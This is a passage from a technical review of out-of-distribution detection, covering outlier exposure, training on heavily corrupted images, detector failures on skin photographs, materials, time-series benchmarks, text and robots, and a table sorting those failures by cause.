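Experiments with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about auxiliary outliers, provide more direct evidence of a trade-off. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, three with outlier exposure and three without. They measured accuracy on images of the same classes from two other collections, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, and averaged the results for each group of three.

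Outlier exposure improved detection but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the training objective, which makes the network uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs.

Uncertainty doesn't have to change the label, since the network still outputs the class with the highest logit, but it can make the label easier to change. Suppose the "cat" logit for a blurred image of a cat is normally 3 above the next highest. If the image shares features with the outliers, training might reduce this lead to 0.2, and a little extra noise could then produce the wrong label.

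How much outlier exposure harms a classifier may depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues used one architecture, one ID dataset and one set of outliers, which they included from the start of training. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outliers after their classifiers had learned their classes, which might disturb those classes less. Li and colleagues' result still shows that a developer can't judge outlier exposure by its AUROC alone.

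### Learning from heavily corrupted images

Networks can sometimes learn from images that people would call pure noise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of the training images with a random value with probability p, but kept the correct labels. They used three sets of small greyscale images, showing handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. With p = 0.75, people can hardly recognise the training images, yet the networks correctly classified 80% to 90% of clean digits and 70% to 80% of clean images in the other two sets. Accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing even when p was more than 0.9.

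The explanation is that random errors average out over many images, as they did for the badly aligned maps in Charpiat and colleagues' study. Suppose a pixel is always white (1) in one class and always black (0) in another, and p is 0.9. The random values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. The pixel's average over the corrupted images is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

in the first class and 0.45 in the second. A single corrupted pixel reveals very little, since its standard deviation is about 0.31. But each class of digits had 5,421 training images, and the average over that many has a typical error of only 0.004.

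Tahmassebpur and colleagues prove that, when the corruption is heavy, a very wide network approximately follows a simple rule. It compares a test image with the average training image of each class and chooses the closest match. If the image has d pixels x₁ to x_d, the score for class i is

(1/d) Σₖ xₖ (mᵢₖ − mₖ),

where mᵢₖ is the average clean value of pixel k in class i and mₖ is its average over all classes. The network never receives the clean images, but their averages survive the corruption. The strength of this signal relative to the noise grows with (1 − p)² × d × n, where n is the number of training images per class. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 therefore takes about 11 times as many images to compensate.

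In experiments, networks of ordinary size followed the rule closely when p was above about 0.9. The researchers don't claim that it makes networks robust on every dataset. It works only if the class averages differ enough to tell the classes apart, which is less likely for photographs of cats and dogs in many positions.

The clean test images are unfamiliar to these networks. Clean digits are mostly black, while the corrupted ones are covered in grey speckle, so a detector that compared an image's average brightness with that of the training data would flag nearly all the clean digits. Yet the networks were most accurate on clean images, whatever the level of corruption in training. An image's distance from the training data can therefore be a poor predictor of whether the network will misclassify it.

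Exposure to corruption did help the networks classify corrupted images, though it didn't teach them to report that the images were corrupted. When Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupted the test digits too, accuracy was highest if the training images had about the same level of corruption. For developers who don't know the level in advance, they suggest training with p at about 0.65, which gave the best overall accuracy across all levels.

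### Methods that aim for both

A method can improve both generalisation and detection if new classes differ from the ID data in features the network does not learn to ignore. In the X-ray example, ignoring grain helped both when the unfamiliar disease changed shapes in the image, but not when the disease looked like grain. Normal X-rays alone don't show which kind of disease will appear.

One solution is to collect more data from where the system will operate. Bai and colleagues do this in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), which uses unlabelled "wild" data to improve both OOD generalisation and detection. Such data can include altered versions of familiar classes and examples of new ones. But good results on those shifts would not show that the method can handle a shift absent from the data.

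Randomly changing the training images is simpler but has mixed effects. Anthony and colleagues trained their skin-lesion networks with small random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, which reduced ID accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector for coloured ink rose by 4.5 to 7.2 points, depending on the ink, although one might expect these changes to make the ink harder to detect. The AUROC of GradNorm, a detector based on gradients, fell by 1.1 to 13 points. Stronger changes reduced ID accuracy by 5.5 points.

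A developer can also avoid the conflict by giving the two jobs to separate programs. The hospital could train its network to ignore grain, use another program to measure the grain in each X-ray, and check how often the network is wrong at each level. If the network misdiagnosed 0.5% of X-rays with light grain, 1% with moderate grain and 10% with heavy grain, the hospital would need to flag only those with heavy grain to stay within the 2% limit at each level. To measure these error rates, the hospital would need correctly diagnosed X-rays at every level of grain. The check would also catch only the faults someone had thought to measure.

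## Where detectors fail in practice

Most of the tests described so far used standard collections of photographs. Researchers have also tested detectors on medical images, materials, sensor readings, text and robots. Some of the failures they found come from the detector, some from the network it relies on, and some from the test itself.

### Ink on skin photographs

An OOD input can be harder to detect when it looks less like the training data, which is the opposite of what people usually expect. Anthony and colleagues found this with skin-lesion networks trained on photographs without ink. Lesions are mostly reddish brown, so red ink looks more like them than black ink does, yet the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink. The researchers call this the "invisible gorilla effect", after an experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white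 shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

The study tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, including skin photographs, chest X-rays, and pictures of metal nuts and pills. On the skin photographs, the researchers compared ink marks and colour charts that were similar in colour to the lesions with others that were not. When the colours differed, AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for detectors that use the network's hidden features and 1.5 points lower for those that use its last layer or output. The largest gaps on manufactured parts came from very small samples. A nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.71 for ink similar in colour to the metal nuts and 0.37 for other ink, but only 16 photographs of nuts had any ink. The researchers also report each detector at its best settings, which a user without OOD examples could not have identified.

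Photographs with red ink might differ from those with black ink in other ways. To control for this, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts that appear beside some lesions, keeping their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still detected the lesion-coloured charts more easily than the black ones.

A second control changed the training images instead. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was on average 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts and trained new networks, AUROC was 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest. The squares had not changed, so the change to the hearts must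 have caused the reversal.

Anthony and colleagues' explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much ID features vary along it, gives little weight to a large shift in a highly variable direction. In an invented example, red ink moves the features by 2 in a direction with a variance of 0.25, and black ink moves them by 6 in a direction with a variance of 9. The contributions to the squared distance are

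red: 2²/0.25 = 16, black: 6²/9 = 4.

Black ink moves the features three times as far but adds only a quarter as much to the score.

To test this explanation, the researchers measured how well each direction in the features separated similar from dissimilar colours. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47, which fits the explanation. But the explanation also requires red ink to move the features in a less variable direction, as it does in the example, and the correlation doesn't test this. The classifier's focus on lesions can't explain every case, because Deep SVDD and another detector, both trained separately from the classifier, had similar gaps without having learned to diagnose lesions.

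The researchers tried two remedies. Randomly changing colours during training narrowed the gap for some detectors and widened it for others. Removing the five directions that best separated the two groups of colours worked more consistently. They found these directions using the colour charts and tested the result on ink, where the gap shrank for several feature-based detectors. But the second remedy needs earlier examples of anomalies in both groups of colours, so a hospital with only normal photographs could not use it.

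### Materials with unfamiliar compositions

Materials scientists use neural networks to predict a compound's properties before paying to simulate or make it. They often look for new compositions, so the most interesting candidates may be those with the least reliable predictions. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested whether 15 post-hoc detectors could flag such candidates. They held out one group of materials at a time, such as carbides or materials with cubic crystals, trained a network on the rest, and checked whether the detectors flagged the held-out group. Five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 usable tests.

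The detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 0.496 to 0.531, about the same as guessing. To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of labelled ID and OOD materials, much like the oracle Li and colleagues used for images.

| Property predicted | Linear classifier with OOD labels | Best detector | Average of 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.522 |
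| Shear modulus (resistance to twisting) | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.524 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Phonon frequency (vibration of atoms) | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

For refractive index and shear modulus, the features contain some information that separates the two groups, but the detectors mostly fail to use it, which Yu and colleagues call a method bottleneck. For the other three properties, even the classifier with OOD labels did no better than guessing. They call this an encoder bottleneck, because the network that encodes the materials has not kept the information.

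The evidence for method bottlenecks is weaker than the labels suggest. In some tests on refractive index and shear modulus, the linear classifier scored between 0.7 and 1.0 while the best detector stayed near 0.5 or 0.6. But the classifier was significantly better than chance in only 32 of the 116 tests on these two properties. The researchers also applied their cut-off for a method bottleneck, a gap of 0.05, to the classifier's lead over the average detector. Its average lead over the best detector was below 0.05.

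Yu and colleagues suggest this happens because each network keeps only the information useful for its own task. Refractive index depends strongly on a material's composition, so retaining the composition helps a network predict it. Bulk modulus can depend on coarser quantities, such as density and average bond stiffness, so a network that predicts it may discard the details that distinguish a carbide from other materials, even though the chemical formula shows them plainly. In support of this explanation, they found that the linear classifier stayed within 0.02 of chance for the last three properties even when the groups differed substantially in composition.

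In 111 of the 264 tests, the network's predictions were no worse for the held-out materials than for familiar ones, so there would have been little reason for a detector aimed at errors to flag the held-out group. In the other 153 tests, detection improved as the predictions got worse. For the best detector, each doubling of the ratio of held-out error to familiar error went with an AUROC about 0.18 higher. The detectors were still poor at finding individual errors. Rejecting the materials with the most unusual scores closed only 14% to 37% of the gap between rejecting predictions at random and rejecting the worst ones first.

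### Time series and an illusion of progress

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a patient's pulse or the load on a server. In the late 2010s, many researchers reported that deep networks could find anomalies in time series, usually after testing the networks on datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a few other sources. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that much of this progress might be an illusion because the datasets had serious faults.

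Many of the tests were trivial. Wu and Keogh could find the anomalies in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86%, with a single line of code. In more than half of the series, they only had to flag any value that differed from the previous one by more than a fixed amount. For example, a limit of 10 would catch the jump in the sequence 10, 11, 10, 12, 30. A high score on these series is therefore no evidence that a deep network is needed. Wu and Keogh used the known answers to find the best limit for each series, so the 86% does not measure how well such a rule would work on new data.

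Some labels were also wrong. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand had five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh identified at least seven other events that equally deserved labels, including Independence Day and a large protest march. A detector that found these events would have scored worse because they counted as false alarms. One of the five labels was for the New York marathon, but Wu and Keogh attribute the change in demand to the clocks going back that day.

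The other two faults concerned how much of the data was anomalous and where the anomalies fell. In some NASA series, a single anomaly covered more than half of the test data, so it was hardly a departure from the usual pattern. In Yahoo's series, many anomalies came near the end, perhaps because recording stopped when a machine failed. A program that always flagged the last reading would have done well.

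Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR archive, in which each test series has exactly one anomaly and a detector only has to locate it. They confirmed some anomalies with a second source, such as a heart recording that showed an abnormal beat at the same moment as a slight change in the pulse. They created others. For example, in a recording of a limping person's right foot, they replaced one step with a step from the left foot, and nine out of ten volunteers could find it by eye.

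Wu and Keogh also compared two detectors on a minute of heartbeats with one abnormal beat. Telemanom, a deep network, trained on the first 3,000 readings. The other method, discord, needs no training data. It compares each stretch of the series with the others and flags the one that differs most from its closest match. Both found the abnormal beat in the clean recording, but only discord still found it after Wu and Keogh added noise. In this single example, comparing parts of the same recording worked better under noise than using a model trained on earlier data.

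Later researchers also questioned how people score detectors. *PaAno* (2026) warns against point adjustment, a convention that counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any reading within it. Suppose a series of 1,000 readings includes an anomaly lasting 100 readings, and a detector flags 5% of readings at random. The detector has a more than 99% chance of flagging at least one reading in the anomaly, and point adjustment would then count all 100 as found.

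| Scoring | Anomalous readings counted as found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading separately | 5 | 45 | 7% |
| Point adjustment | 100 | 45 | 82% |

The random detector has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of the 100 anomalous readings, so point adjustment nearly always gives it full credit. *PaAno* therefore drops the adjustment and uses TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark by Liu and Paparrizos with corrected labels. It also includes threshold-independent measures, because choosing the threshold with the best test result also inflates scores.

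Simple methods often do best when the tests are better. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) describes several such comparisons, including Liu and Paparrizos's finding that classical methods and simpler networks outperform complex ones. According to *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025), the same problem affects anomaly detection more widely. On current benchmarks, an algorithm that only checks each feature for extreme values is competitive with the best deep networks. Yet it can't find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither of the anomaly's coordinates is extreme. Röchner and colleagues also argue that the benchmarks don't reflect the variety of applications, which makes it hard for users to choose a detector. They propose studying detectors on groups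 of applications that share relevant characteristics.

The old collections are still in use. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares classical and deep methods on the Numenta benchmark, five years after Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon it. The UCR archive can't replace every older collection, because each of its series tracks only one variable. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) reports a severe lack of reliable data for detectors that monitor many sensors at once.

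### Text from another source

In Li and colleagues' test on text, the language model BART was right on 96.3% of ID examples, but detectors using its confidence scores accepted nearly all of SNLI, an OOD dataset of sentences taken from image captions. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID data, they also accepted more than 92% of a second OOD dataset, QNLI. A detector that accepted inputs at random at the same rate would have accepted 95%.

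QNLI is a better test than SNLI because its task differs from the one in the training data. Each QNLI example pairs a question with a sentence that may or may not contain the answer. As with images, Li and colleagues' explanation is that BART can be sure a label fits a pair of sentences even if the pair comes from another task.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cites a summariser trained on BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". Models that write text have no fixed set of labels, so they need other kinds of score to detect OOD inputs. A common one averages the features of all the tokens in a text and measures the Mahalanobis distance of that average from the ID data. Hofmann and colleagues point out that averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose every ID text has two tokens with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while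 an OOD text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to about (0, 0), so the detector can't separate them.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If zₛ is the list of features for token s, its weight is

aₛ = exp(β w·zₛ) / Σₜ exp(β w·zₜ),

where w is a direction learned from ID data and β controls how unequal the weights are. At β = 0, every token has the same weight, which gives the plain average again. With β = 1 and w = (1, 1), the ID text's tokens have weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so its weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96). The OOD text's tokens have equal weights, so its average is still (0, 0), and the two texts are now easy to tell apart. The full method uses many such directions.

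The researchers tested a summariser trained on XSum, a collection of news articles. The table gives the share of OOD texts that each detector wrongly accepted (FPR95).

| Source of OOD text | Mahalanobis | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 92% | 74% | 13% |
| 38 other news publications | 64% | 36% | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0% |

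Articles from other publishers were much harder to detect than posts and dialogues, and AP-OOD improved detection most on those articles. All three detectors used the same token features, so the older ones left some of the information in those features unused.

AP-OOD helped much less with translation from English to French. On average it accepted 70% of OOD texts, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. It accepted 88% of legal texts and 94% of the articles in one news collection. But that collection comes from the same translation competition as the training data, so it may not differ much from what the model had learned to translate.

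The best earlier method for translation was perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model. Its average AUROC was lower for summaries (0.638) than for translations (0.723). Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this is because an article has many good summaries, so a summariser may be uncertain about its wording even when the article is familiar. A sentence has fewer good translations, so uncertainty is a better sign that something is wrong.

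These experiments all used models trained on a known, fairly narrow set of texts. Large language models train on much of the web, often in several stages, and companies rarely publish the data. Hofmann and colleagues say this makes the ID distribution ambiguous. A recipe is clearly OOD for a model that summarises news. For a general chatbot, recipes may be common in the first stage of training and absent from a later one that teaches the model to answer questions. Whether a recipe is OOD then depends on which stage counts as the reference. It is also hard to find test data that was certainly not in such a model's training data.

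### Robots that learn from successful runs

Many robots learn a task by imitating human demonstrations, which normally show the task going well. A robot can fail in many ways, though. One trained to put a square on a peg may drop the square or leave it tilted. Collecting examples of failures takes time, and researchers recorded about 2,000 runs for one earlier detector. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that needs only successful runs.

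FAIL-Detect first scores each moment of a robot's run. In the version that worked best, a flow converts features of the camera images and the robot's position into a vector z. For familiar observations, z should resemble a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a large squared length ‖z‖² suggests that something is wrong. This rule flags only large values, so unlike a typicality test, it would miss an unfamiliar observation that the flow mapped close to zero.

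The detector then sets a different threshold for each moment, based on the scores of other successful runs. Suppose the score is normally about 5 while the robot picks up an object and about 1 while it carries the object. A fixed threshold of 6 would miss a score of 4 during carrying, but a threshold of 2 for that stage would catch it. The detector sets these thresholds using conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often an alarm is raised during a successful run. This guarantee assumes that future successful runs resemble those used to set the thresholds.

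Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect found failures more accurately and faster than earlier detectors, both in simulation and on real robots. In one test, a robot that had learned to fold a flat towel was given a crumpled one, next to a spatula that was not present in training. In another, it had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones.

The robot sometimes succeeded in these unfamiliar conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a difference in what a robot observes does not always lead to failure. A detector that responds to the green towel may therefore stop a run that would have succeeded. A detector can also miss a failure, because these robots choose their actions partly at random and may choose badly in a familiar scene. If it scores only observations, it can't detect the mistake until the effects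 become visible.

### Deliberate changes

None of these tests used inputs designed to defeat the detector. An attacker can make small changes to an image, often too slight for people to notice, so that a detector accepts an OOD image or rejects an ID one. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, describe a way to train detectors to withstand both kinds of change, and note that defences against one kind often fail against the other. A detector's AUROC on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker.

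### Sorting the failures by cause

The failures in this section have at least six causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The features lack the information | Carbides, for a network that predicts bulk modulus | Train the network differently, or check the original input |
| The features contain the information but the score misses it | Texts whose features cancel out when averaged | Use a better score, or labelled anomalies that show which features matter |
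| The score measures something else | BART's confident labels for another task | Use a score that measures the intended target |
| The test has wrong labels or trivial cases | Unlabelled holidays in the taxi data | Correct or replace the test |
| Nobody has defined "in-distribution" | A recipe sent to a general chatbot | Decide which inputs the system should flag |
| Someone altered the input on purpose | A slightly changed image that evades detection | Train the detector on altered inputs |

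More normal data would not reliably solve any of these problems. It can't correct a test's labels, for instance, and predicting bulk modulus may still not require a network to learn which materials are carbides. Earlier examples of anomalies help most when the features already contain the information needed to detect them, as with the ink marks. A failure can also have several causes. Black ink is hard to detect partly because the Mahalanobis score discounts variable features, but detectors that do not use this score also have difficulty with it.

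The causes can be hard to tell apart from results alone. Yu and colleagues diagnose a method bottleneck when a classifier with OOD labels separates the groups but the detectors do not. Balachandran found the same pattern in a test that had mislabelled familiar memos as OOD, so the detectors were right to accept them. The diagnosis therefore requires checking that the inputs labelled OOD were absent from the training data. Yu and colleagues met this condition by removing each group of materials before training the network.
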